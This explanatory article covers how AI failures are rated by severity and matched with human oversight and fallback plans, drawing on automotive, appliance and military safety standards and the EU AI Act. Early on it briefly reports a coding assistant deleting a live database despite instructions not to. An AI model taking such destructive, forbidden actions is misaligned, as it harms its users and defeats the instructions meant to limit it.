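# Rating AI failures by the harm they would do, and matching human oversight and fallback plans to the rating

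## What does it mean to weigh an AI failure by the harm it would do?

AI systems recommend songs, choose washing programmes, steer cars, draft medical advice and trade shares, and all of them fail sometimes. A severity-weighted risk rating helps people judge which failures need the most protection against them. It combines how often a system is likely to fail with how much harm would follow. Organisations use the rating to decide how closely people must watch the system, whether they can overrule it, and what takes over when it breaks down. The method comes from safety engineering, where it has been used for decades, and regulators and companies have been applying it to AI since the late 2010s.

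Most of the vocabulary is older than AI too. A *failure* is any event in which a system gives a wrong output, acts too late or stops working. A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a car steering when it should not. The usual starting point for defining *harm* is ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who write safety standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. AI can also harm people in ways this definition leaves out, such as by wrongly refusing them a loan, so NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's guidance on AI, includes threats to civil liberties and harm to whole communities.

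*Severity* is how bad the harm would be if it happened. It depends largely on whether anyone can undo the harm. The British product safety regulator, OPSS, notes that the EU's alert system for dangerous consumer products has four severity categories, and that the choice between them depends partly on whether the victim can recover.

*Risk* is the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The probability of harm can be far lower than the probability of failure. A car whose steering jams at walking pace in an empty car park has failed as completely as one whose steering jams on a motorway, but probably nobody gets hurt. ISO/IEC break the probability of harm into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. *Residual risk* is the risk left once the safeguards are in place. It is never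 zero, and engineers call a product safe when this risk is low enough for society to tolerate.

### Why the error rate is a poor guide

Most published tests of AI report only the share of tasks that a system gets right. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that this figure does not distinguish a harmless formatting slip from a deleted file. They study AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions and not only by writing text. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

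Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, tried to measure how much an error rate can hide. Wang put 10,000 factual questions to 21 freely downloadable language models and had other AI models grade each answer, from 0 for a correct one up to 4 for confident invention. To describe how quickly errors thin out as they get worse, Wang borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes:

log₁₀ N = a − b·m

Here N is the number of errors with severity m or higher, and a small b means that severe errors are relatively common. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but b was 0.655 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 1.122 for Ministral-14B. In the upper part of the scale, N therefore falls by a factor of about 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about 13 for Ministral-14B with each extra point of severity. Minor errors were also a weak guide to major ones. When Wang extrapolated from mistakes on easy questions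 to severe mistakes on hard ones, the forecast was too low for 17 of the 21 models.

The measurement is fragile, though. When Wang merged the nine severity levels into five, the new ranking of the models by b had almost no relation to the original (a rank correlation of 0.16). The finding that some models with equal error rates differ in their worst errors seems well supported, but how much they differ depends a lot on the severity scale.

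Counting wrong statements also misses the harm a system can do by leaving something out. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 real cases in which a physician had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants of them. Board-certified doctors rated how harmful it would be to take or omit each possible step. The AI models made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, typically a failure to mention a test or treatment the patient needed.

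Severity cannot replace accuracy, because a system that does very little can look very safe. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) ranked 32 voice systems once by accuracy and once by severity-weighted errors, counting a threat to life ten times as heavily as an ordinary annoyance. The two rankings agreed only loosely (a rank correlation of 0.48). One of the three systems with the lowest risk scores, Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, had a strict accuracy of 9%. Its risk score was low mostly because it asked for clarification, which it did in 73% of the cases that called for a protective response.

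### Expected loss as a product of three factors

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a compact way to put frequency and severity together:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure and the level of automation) × expected severity, given harm

The result is the average loss per decision. If there is no loss without harm, this is the probability of harm times the average severity of the harm. If there is also no harm without a failure, the probability of harm is the probability of failure times the probability that a failure turns into harm. The level of automation appears only in the probability that a failure turns into harm because Srivastava and Sah assume that automating a system further does not make it fail more or less often.

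The first factor is technical, and better models and more testing reduce it. The third reflects what is at stake where the system operates. It is often hard to change, although a spending limit on an AI purchasing agent would reduce it. Oversight and fallback act mainly on the second. A reviewer who catches a wrong dose before the nurse gives it prevents the harm but does not make the AI more accurate.

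An example with invented figures shows how the factors trade off.

| | Washing machine misjudges a load | Car's steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 1 in 100 cycles | 1 in 10 million trips |
| Probability of harm, given failure | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cost when harm occurs | €2 | €10 million |
| Expected loss | €0.02 per cycle | €0.20 per trip |

The steering failure is 100,000 times rarer than the washing machine failure, but its expected loss is ten times larger. Anyone who ranked the two products by error rate would assign engineers to the washing machine instead of the steering.

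The same figures also show what a safeguard is worth. Suppose the car gets a second steering motor that takes over in nine failures out of ten. The main motor fails as often as before, but the middle factor drops from 0.2 to 0.02 and the expected loss falls to two cents a trip, level with the washing machine. A person who inspected every load of washing could save at most two cents a cycle, so nobody would pay for the inspection. (An average of this kind treats one ruinous loss like many trivial ones, which is among the ways a severity rating can mislead.)

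Srivastava and Sah give a made-up case of a lender whose AI decides 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails in 3% of them, and each harmful failure costs $50,000. With almost no human review, 85% of failures go through and the lender loses $1,275,000 a month on average. With reviewers who let only 15% through, the loss falls to $225,000, a saving far larger than the $100,000 the reviewers cost. The saving depends on how good the reviewers are. The automated process already stops 15 of every 100 failures, and reviewers would have to raise that to about 22 to cover their own cost. They might not manage that if they tend to accept whatever the machine proposes, a habit known as automation bias.

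The formula's assumptions are also open to doubt. It leaves out the harm a badly designed system can do even when it works exactly as designed. Srivastava and Sah concede that automation could change the failure rate after all, for instance if companies test their most automated systems harder. They also expect an AI agent to do more damage per failure when it takes many steps before anyone notices, so automation would raise the third factor as well as the second. The three-factor split is still useful for seeing where a safeguard acts, but using it to forecast actual losses requires data that mostly do not exist yet.

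Their main case study has the same problem. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that activated dormant code, and the firm lost $440 million within 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah estimate that kill switches and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, and that better testing would have cut it to $45 million. But they infer a failure probability of 0.98 from this one loss, and a single event cannot support that figure. The case does show that human operators stopped the system far too late.

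### Who can step in, and what takes over

How much people can do about a failure depends on where they stand in the process. Singapore's privacy regulator distinguishes three arrangements in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, which dates from January 2020:

- **Human-in-the-loop**: the system proposes and a person decides. A doctor asks an AI for possible diagnoses, then makes the diagnosis.
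- **Human-over-the-loop**: the system acts while a person supervises and can take over. A navigation system plans the route, and the driver can change it on the way.
- **Human-out-of-the-loop**: the system decides and acts with nobody able to intervene in the single case. An online shop's software picks which products to show each visitor.

The ride-hailing company Grab, one of PDPC's examples, chose the last arrangement for matching drivers with passengers. It makes more than 5,000 matches a minute, too many for people to review, and a poor match rarely hurts anyone.

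These labels describe who has authority, but authority alone doesn't ensure protection. Srivastava and Sah rate a system's level of automation from 0 to 1 on three counts: who makes the decision, how hard it is to override the system, and how slowly failures come to light. They use the worst of the three scores. A system is therefore rated close to fully automated if a clerk must approve every decision but has no means of spotting a bad one in time. This seems right, because an average would let the clerk's formal approval offset their inability to spot bad decisions.

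How much unreliability is acceptable also depends on how much humans are involved. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds in 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably in the rest may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work before it takes effect. The same agent may be unacceptable if it runs unattended. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a similar concern that people have less chance to intervene before a failure does harm because agents act with more autonomy.

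Sometimes a person can't step in quickly enough, as in high-speed trading, which PDPC give as a case where putting a human in the loop is not feasible. Such a system needs a *fallback plan*, which sets out what person or machine takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The simplest plan is to switch the system off. That works for a heater, which can do no further harm once it is cold, but works badly where people depend on the service. Wu and colleagues included a comparison in which the patient's doctor did nothing, and this carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the AI models they tested. A medical AI that gives no answer when it is unsure therefore needs a doctor who can take over.

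### Where the rule came from

Engineers matched protection to harm long before AI became a concern. American aviation authorities, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but they would not set that target for the failure of a reading light. ISO/IEC advise designers to remove the hazard first, then add guards, and only then rely on warnings and instructions, since guards can fail and users may ignore instructions. Human oversight of an AI system shares some of the weakness of a warning label, because it works only if a person does the right thing at the right moment.

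The idea reached European AI policy through a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission. In the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), they observed that an AI recommending songs does not raise the same concerns as one recommending a critical medical treatment. The final version, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), followed more than 500 public comments and set out seven requirements. The requirement on technical robustness and safety includes a fallback plan in case something goes wrong, and the experts wanted the level of safety measures to depend on the size of the risk. The guidelines had no legal force. A self-assessment checklist followed in July 2020, and the EU AI Act later introduced binding rules.

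The experts did not supply a scale. NIST also wants the highest risks to get the most urgent and thorough treatment, and wants development and deployment to stop where catastrophic risks are present, but it leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will bear. The formula implies that the best level of automation falls as the possible harm grows, but Srivastava and Sah have no measurements of how quickly the chance of harm rises as human involvement falls. So carmakers, appliance manufacturers, lawmakers and AI companies have each had to decide for themselves how much oversight, and what kind of backup, a given harm calls for.

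## How do engineers rate a fault in a car or a washing machine?

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, first published in 2011 and updated in a second edition in 2018. The standard is voluntary, but carmakers require their suppliers by contract to follow it, according to *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, a guide from Jama Software, which sells software for managing such requirements. Engineers give each hazard an ASIL from A (lowest) to D (highest). A rating of QM, short for quality management, is below A and means that ordinary good engineering is enough.

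Engineers assume that a part has failed and ask what would happen next, so the rating does not depend on how often the part fails. In terms of Srivastava and Sah's formula, they estimate the probability that a failure turns into harm and the severity of that harm. The rating then determines how hard the developer must work to keep failures rare.

### Three scores and a table

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) describes a procedure in which developers define what the system should do, list the ways it could malfunction, and place each malfunction in a driving situation. For example, headlights going out on an unlit road at night is a different event from headlights going out at noon. Developers then give each event three scores.

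| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Almost never | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light to moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of people can avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low | At least 90% can usually avoid it |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium: 1–10% of operating time | Difficult or impossible to control |
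| 4 | (no such class) | High | (no such class) |

Severity covers only injuries to people, so a fault that ruins the engine and hurts nobody is rated S0. Exposure measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault could hurt someone, regardless of how often the fault occurs. Controllability is the chance that the driver, or someone else on the road, prevents the harm after the failure.

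Once a team agrees on the scores, it looks up the rating in the table below. Each cell lists the ratings for C1, C2 and C3, in that order.

| | S1 | S2 | S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A |
| E2 | QM, QM, QM | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B |
| E3 | QM, QM, A | QM, A, B | A, B, C |
| E4 | QM, A, B | A, B, C | B, C, D |

Schildbach gives a shortcut, which is to add the three numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, while 6 or less gives QM. A zero on any scale also gives QM, whatever the other two scores are. Half of the 36 combinations in the table give QM, and only one (S3, E4, C3) gives D.

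Adding makes sense because the scales are roughly logarithmic. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, a 2013 article by the engineers Chris Hobbs and Patrick Lee, explains that neighbouring classes of exposure differ by about a factor of ten, and so do neighbouring classes of controllability. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the underlying quantities, so the table approximates

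log₁₀(risk) ≈ S + E + C + constant

and each step from A towards D stands for roughly ten times the risk. The weak term is S. The table treats a life-threatening injury as ten times as bad as a severe one, and nobody derived that ratio from data. The scale also stops at S3, so a fault that could kill one person gets the same score as a fault that could kill forty.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) works through a lane-keeping example. Another vehicle partly blocks the lane, and the automated car fails to react, stays in the middle of the lane and hits it. The crash could kill someone (S3) and nobody is likely to prevent it (C3), but the situation is uncommon (E2). The numbers add up to 8, so the hazard is rated B. If such obstructions happened every day on that road (E4), the same behaviour would be rated D.

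The rating of a hazard with S3 and E3 depends on how well people can cope with it. If nearly every driver can prevent the harm (C1), the total is 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 and the rating is A. The rating rises to B at C2 and to C at C3.

These scores leave a lot to judgement. According to the article in Electronic Design, it is unclear which drivers make up the 90% in class C2, and exposure to black ice on a bridge differs between Florida and Manitoba. To narrow the range of answers, SAE International, a professional body for vehicle engineers, published *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018), known as J2980, with a method and example ratings. It covers only collisions caused by faults in motion control, such as steering and braking, in passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. SAE's committee started with these faults because they generally get the highest ratings. A company building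 self-driving lorries would have to adapt the examples.

### A car with no driver

A carmaker may face this jump from A to C when it removes the driver. Suppose a fault makes a car drift slowly towards the edge of its lane. Almost any driver would notice and correct the drift, but with nobody at the wheel, the score goes from C1 to C3. The same part fails no more often than before, but the risk is about a hundred times higher and the developer has to meet much stricter demands.

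Schildbach expects C3 to become the normal score from automation level 3 upwards. At level 3, the car drives itself under some conditions and may ask a person to take over. The score then depends on whether drivers do so in time, which cannot be taken for granted. At levels 4 and 5, the car does not rely on anyone to take over, and the people on board might be blind or have no driving licence.

The article in Electronic Design went too far in concluding that every safety-related component of a driverless car would need a D. A hazard with the worst possible controllability score reaches D only if it is also potentially fatal and exposure to it is high. The lane-keeping case had that score and got a B. The article also acknowledges in a footnote that people outside the vehicle count too.

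*Towards a Skill- And Ability-Based Development Process for Self-Aware Automated Road Vehicles* (2017) shows how much a hazard's rating can depend on whether other drivers are able to react. It describes an unmanned vehicle that drives on the hard shoulder to protect road works. If the vehicle swerved into moving traffic at full steering lock, other drivers could hardly avoid it, so the hazard gets C3 and a D. If it crossed the line slowly, they could react, so the hazard gets C1 and a B. The engineers therefore proposed limiting the steering angle to 3° while the vehicle follows the works, to give other drivers time to get out of the way.

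Removing the driver also removes the easiest backup. A conventional driver-assistance system can switch itself off when it detects a fault, because a person is still driving. A self-driving car has to keep operating, at least until it can stop somewhere reasonable. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose measuring how well it does this. Half of the team works for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck. They supplement controllability with two properties of the vehicle:

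- *Transferability* is the ability to hand control to a fallback system that brings the vehicle to a stable, lower-risk state before the fault causes harm.
- *Predictability* is how well people nearby can anticipate what the vehicle will do before they have to commit to a response of their own.

Transferability has four classes, from T0 (a seamless handover to a full backup) to T3 (no workable fallback). Shinde and colleagues assign the class from the lower end of the confidence interval for the fallback's success rate, not from the raw rate. This matters when there are few tests. A fallback that worked in all 20 tests could still have a true success rate as low as 86%, at 95% confidence.

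Engineers also compare the class a system is designed to meet with the class that tests support in a particular setting. A lorry might have a fully redundant braking and steering system, designed as T0, that is meant to bring it to the hard shoulder. If the shoulder is blocked and the lorry can only stop in its lane, the evidence might support no better than T2. A gap of two classes invalidates the claim for those conditions, and the company must change the design or keep the lorry off such roads.

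This is a useful way to expose a backup that would do little in practice. But feeding the result directly into the rating table would be risky, because ISO 26262 has engineers rate a hazard as if the system's own safeguards were absent. A developer who lowered the controllability score because of a good fallback would relax the safety requirements on the system that contains the fallback. Shinde and colleagues offer their measures as supplementary evidence, which seems the right use for them. Companies would also still have to set the thresholds between the classes for each type of vehicle and each operating environment.

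### What a higher level demands

For hardware, a higher level means a lower permitted failure rate. Schildbach gives the targets in *fit*, or failures per billion hours. Random hardware failures that violate a safety goal must stay within 10 fit at level D and 100 fit at levels B and C. The target for D is therefore one failure in 100 million hours, ten times the rate that American aviation authorities aim for with catastrophic failures. Schildbach considers the failure rates that ISO 26262 permits too high for the public to accept self-driving cars, although finished systems usually fail much less often than their targets allow.

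Software has no comparable target, because it does not wear out at random. A bug is there from the first day and shows up whenever the conditions are right. Duplicating the program helps little, since even independent teams tend to make the same mistakes. The level therefore regulates how people write and check the software. Jama Software lists what changes:

- Plain-language requirements are acceptable at A, but the standard increasingly recommends more formal models as the level rises.
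- Tests must cover more of the code. The most demanding measure requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For an airbag that fires only if two sensors agree, that means testing each sensor's effect separately.
- The people who review and assess the work must be more independent of those who did it.

Engineers assign the level to a safety goal, such as "the car must not steer without a command", and every requirement that serves the goal inherits that level. Rating whole components instead leads to mistakes. Jama Software gives the example of a car's climate control, where cabin comfort is rated QM, but the same hardware also clears the windscreen, and losing sight of the road is a hazard.

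Developers can reduce the burden by splitting a requirement between two redundant parts. A level D requirement can be split into B and B, C and A, or D and QM. If QM counts as 0, A as 1 and so on up to 4 for D, each permitted pair adds up to the level of the original requirement. The split is valid only if the parts are sufficiently independent. Software separation alone does not make two programs on one chip independent enough, because a fault in the chip could disable both. This would be a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables a system and its backup together.

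### Three classes for household appliances

Appliance manufacturers use a coarser scheme from two standards of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC): IEC 60730-1, for automatic controls such as thermostats, and IEC 60335-1, for complete household appliances. An official clarification, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2007), gives the rule for complete appliances. Software that only makes the appliance work is class A. Protective software is class B if its failure would be dangerous only together with another fault in the appliance, and class C if its failure would be dangerous on its own.

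A room thermostat is a typical class A control. If its software misreads the temperature, the room gets too warm or too cold, but nobody gets hurt as long as the heater has its own protection against overheating.

The door lock of a washing machine usually belongs in class B. In a machine that also has a switch to cut power to the motor when the door opens, software that releases the lock mid-spin can injure someone only if the switch has failed too.

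A gas burner control is class C. It opens the valve, lights the gas and checks for a flame. If the flame goes out and the software leaves the valve open, gas builds up and can explode even if nothing else is faulty.

Intertek's *What Product Development Teams Need to Know* (2026), from a product testing company, explains what each class requires under IEC 60730-1. Class A controls need no functional safety evaluation. A class B control must stay safe after any single fault, which engineers check by deliberately introducing faults. A class C control must also stay safe after a second fault, which usually requires two separate channels or one channel with an independent monitor. For both B and C, evaluators look at how the company developed and tested its software. Most household appliances need class B, according to Microchip's *Software Classes*, a chipmaker's guide.

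Intertek and the IEC clarification differ slightly on where class B ends and class C begins. Intertek reserves class C for special hazards such as explosions, and puts protection against fire, shock and injury in class B. Under the IEC clarification, software that is the only thing preventing a fire would be class C. A manufacturer can avoid the question by adding a thermal cut-out that works without software. A software fault is then dangerous only if the cut-out also fails, so the software is class B under either definition.

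Unlike the car scheme, the appliance scheme leaves out exposure and controllability. The possibility that the user will react in time does not lower a fault's rating, which is sensible for machines that people leave running while they are out. The scheme also suggests a simple way to use AI in an appliance. A neural network that estimates the size of a load and picks a programme can stay in class A if separate software controls the door lock and the heater.

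That separation has become more prominent in the appliance standard. IEC's *Amendment 1* (October 2025) adds definitions of safety-related software and of the partitioning that keeps other software from interfering with it. It does not change the subclause on protective software that the 2007 clarification covered. But that clarification applied to the fourth edition, and the class letters seem to matter less in the sixth, which the amendment updates. Its new rule for appliances with a door or cover that shields people from harmful light requires developers to control a listed set of faults if that protection depends on software, without naming a class. Intertek was still using the letters for IEC 60730-1 in May 2026.

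A household robot is harder to fit into this scheme because it moves around people. IEC is preparing a separate standard for such robots, IEC 63682, originally numbered 60335-2-123. The German edition of the draft, VDE's *Robots for household and similar use* (2026), was open for comments until 15 July 2026, so manufacturers had no finished standard to follow in mid-2026. The draft covers indoor appliances. The original proposal, in BSI's *Household and similar electrical appliances*, excluded robot vacuum cleaners, which already have their own standard.

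### How much control the software has

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, states that past data cannot show how likely a particular piece of software is to fail. Engineers therefore replace probability with a category of control, based on the software's power to act, and combine it with severity to assign a level from 1 (strictest) to 5.

| Control by the software | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
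|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: acts, and nothing can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: acts, but there is time for an independent safeguard or an operator to intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: something else must complete the command, and independent backups exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: informs an operator, who need not act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
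| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This scale is broader than the car scheme's, which counts only injuries. Its "catastrophic" category includes death, permanent total disability, irreversible environmental damage and losses of $10 million or more. At level 1, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At level 2, they may skip the code analysis, and at level 3 they may also skip the design analysis. Level 4 requires only safety-specific testing.

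If software that looks for signs of an engine fire in an aircraft only adds to what the crew already know, it is classed as influential, and because a crash is possible, it is rated level 3. If the same software can shut down the engine before anyone could stop it, it is rated level 1.

The schemes differ most in how much the ability to intervene lowers a rating. In ISO 26262, good controllability lowers the rating of a potentially fatal hazard by up to two levels. In the military table, autonomous and semi-autonomous software are both at level 1 when the outcome could be catastrophic, even if there is time to intervene. The rating is less strict only if the software cannot complete the action alone. The military rule is more cautious and looks better suited to systems whose supervisors have little to do until something goes wrong.

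### Fitting machine learning into the schemes

Engineers designed these schemes for systems whose correct behaviour they can write down. A brake that does not respond has malfunctioned, but a neural network that mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow may have no broken part and no bug, because it is doing what its training produced. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while a companion standard, ISO 21448, covers systems that work as designed but not well enough for the situation.

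ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends both standards to AI in cars. It applies whether the AI performs a function, such as detecting pedestrians, or serves as a safeguard for something else. It adds no new severity scale and leaves hazard analysis to the existing standards, so a neural network that steers a car gets its level from the same three scores as a steering motor.

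The proof is different for AI. ISO considered the uses of AI too varied, and the technology too fast-moving, for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers instead build a structured argument for their own project, called a *safety case*, using evidence such as details of the training data, the tests and the monitoring of cars on the road. Making a safety case is more honest than inventing a failure rate for a neural network. But two companies with the same ASIL can offer very different evidence, which a buyer or regulator will find harder to compare than two figures in fit.

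The specification is likely to change. ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026, and has abandoned two preliminary projects to revise it. The 2024 edition remains in force.

A broader specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will apply across industries. It builds on ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which offers guidance but sets no requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says the new project is needed because the general safety standards do not fully cover AI, which makes it hard for companies to use AI in safety-critical systems. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the first part will set requirements for AI inside a safety function, for conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and for AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. Like the thermal cut-out in an appliance, a conventional guard limits the harm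 without anyone having to prove that the AI is right.

All three parts were still in progress in May 2026, according to *IEC TC 65* (Belliardi, 2026), a presentation by the secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation. Comments on the third part, which contains examples, had closed on 10 April. Belliardi warns that AI in manufacturing must meet the existing safety standards in the meantime. These standards rely on engineers being able to reproduce an incident and repair the component that caused it. But a neural network's failure may never recur in the same form, and repairing it may mean retraining the whole model.

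## When does European law treat an AI failure as dangerous?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is legally binding and applies across industries, whereas engineers wrote the rating schemes for cars and appliances for their own industries. Like ISO/IEC, the Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity. That definition is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act as it has stood since July 2026.

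Lawmakers sorted AI systems into four levels under the Act, and nobody calculates a score. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an online overview, lists the levels as unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. Companies may not sell or use AI for purposes at the unacceptable level, such as social scoring. High-risk AI is legal, but its developers have many duties. A system is high-risk either because of its role in a product, such as a lift or a toy, or because lawmakers put its use on a list that includes hiring and credit scoring.

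The Act covers only AI, meaning software that infers from its input how to produce an output. A gas burner control that follows fixed rules is outside the Act, however dangerous its failure would be, and has to meet other safety laws.

### Two ways to be a safety component

Article 6(1) covers AI in products and classes a system as high-risk only if it meets two conditions. It must be a *safety component* of a product that falls under certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. The product must also need a *third-party conformity assessment*, in which an independent body checks before sale that it meets the legal requirements. The safety laws cover toys, lifts, medical devices, gas appliances, pressure equipment, cars and aircraft, among other things.

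A component qualifies if it has a *safety function*, meaning that the provider (usually the company that develops the AI) intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A component with another purpose also qualifies if its failure would endanger people or property.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended this definition in July 2026 because the old wording risked covering AI that poses little danger. The new text specifies what a safety function is and excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency and similar purposes, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

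Companies can turn to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) for concrete cases. The draft came out on 19 May, before the amendment.

| AI system | Purpose | What its failure could do | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion optimiser in a household gas appliance | Save energy | Cause carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion | Yes, if the design allows this |
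| Heating scheduler that learns a household's habits | Save energy | Cause discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Control of lift doors | Run the lift efficiently | Injure a passenger | Yes |
| Lane assistance in a car | Improve the driving experience | Steer the car into a collision | Yes |
| Camera system that stops a factory robot when someone comes close | Prevent injury | Leave the person unprotected | Yes |
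| Most AI in washing machines and refrigerators | Comfort, convenience or saving energy | Cause inconvenience or worse performance | No |

The combustion optimiser and the heating scheduler have the same purpose, so only the consequences of failure distinguish them. The classification also depends on the product's design. If an independent device reliably shut off the gas whenever combustion became unsafe, a mistake by the optimiser would probably no longer endanger anyone, and the optimiser would no longer belong in the category. Appliance makers already use thermal cut-outs this way to get their software into a lower class.

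An ordinary smart thermostat, like the heating scheduler, is not a safety component. But a thermostat is one if its failure could endanger health, so a thermostat whose failure could leave a frail person without heating through a freezing night might qualify. The European Commission also mentions smart door locks and child locks as possible exceptions among household functions, particularly where children or vulnerable people use them.

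The European Commission defines *endangerment* as an increase in hazard. AI can endanger people by putting a product into an unsafe state or keeping it there, by blocking a protective response, or by enabling a hazardous operation. Harm includes injury, illness, damage to property, and psychological trauma that seriously affects a person's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. Inconvenience, slightly worse service, damage to a company's reputation and purely financial loss do not count. Failures include wrong outputs, late outputs, outages and a gradual loss of accuracy.

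The developer starts by assuming a failure, as in a car's hazard analysis. But the draft has no severity scale, so a crushed finger and a fatal crash both meet the test. It also sets no numerical threshold for probability, although the danger must be more than theoretical. Unlike the car standard, it does not include controllability, so lane assistance is a safety component even if almost any driver could correct the steering.

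The amendment also created a small ambiguity, because the definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but the clause that brings dangerous convenience features back into the category mentions only health and safety. For example, it is unclear whether a water-saving AI feature that could flood a kitchen without hurting anyone would count as a safety component.

### A dangerous component is not enough

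Many products fall outside the high-risk category because the law doesn't require a third party to assess them. Manufacturers of simple, low-risk products generally assess the products themselves and declare that they comply with the law. For more complex or dangerous products, EU law usually involves a *notified body*, an independent organisation officially authorised to assess them.

Many connected devices fall under the EU's radio equipment law, and the European Commission notes that manufacturers may assess the safety of such equipment themselves. Under the amendment, an outside assessment does not count toward high-risk status if it is required only because of a risk unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. So a connected thermostat whose failure could endanger someone would be a safety component but apparently not high-risk, unless another product law required an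 outside check of its safety. The classification depends on how dangerous lawmakers considered the whole product, perhaps long before it contained AI.

A product can also meet the condition without an outside examination. The law on toys lets some manufacturers skip the notified body if they follow official technical standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The European Commission still counts such toys as needing third-party assessment, because a manufacturer's choice of assessment procedure should not change how risky the toy is considered. The European Parliament and Council confirmed that manufacturers keep this choice, but those who skip the notified body must also apply standards or official specifications that cover the AI Act's requirements.

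### What the label requires

Under Article 9, providers must manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. They start with safer design and end with information for users, which is the order ISO/IEC recommend, and add training where appropriate. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. The Act does not set these thresholds or define acceptable risk.

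Article 14 deals with human oversight, which must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its limits and notice when something goes wrong,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- ignore, override or reverse its output,
- bring it to a halt in a safe state, for instance with a stop button.

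These abilities matter only if overseers use them in time, and experiments and accident records can show whether they do. Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers for only one use, identifying people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities.

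Article 15 of the Act requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, so the fallback plan that the 2019 ethics guidelines asked for is only one option. A provider without a backup would need to show that the system is robust in some other way. The wording allows for differences between products, since a lift can usually stop and wait for help but a medical device may have to keep working.

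### Why cars are mostly outside these duties

Lane assistance is a safety component, but Articles 9, 14 and 15 do not apply to it directly because the Act leaves cars and aircraft mostly to their own sectoral laws. The amendment moved machinery into the same group, so machinery law will set the detailed requirements for the camera system that stops a factory robot.

The European Parliament and Council expect these sectoral laws to incorporate matching requirements "in due course". For machinery, the new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. For now, carmakers follow vehicle law and the UN rules for self-driving vehicles. This arrangement spares manufacturers overlapping checks, but it means the AI Act's label adds little protection for drivers until lawmakers update the vehicle rules.

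By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where laws on other products already protect people at least as well as particular duties in the Act do, so that manufacturers do not have to meet both.

### Hiring, credit and the person who decides

Purely financial loss does not make a product component dangerous, but AI that helps a bank refuse a loan can be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and the European Commission gives as examples sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing creditworthiness. Lawmakers judged the possible harm in advance for each type of use as a whole, and much of that harm is to people's rights and opportunities.

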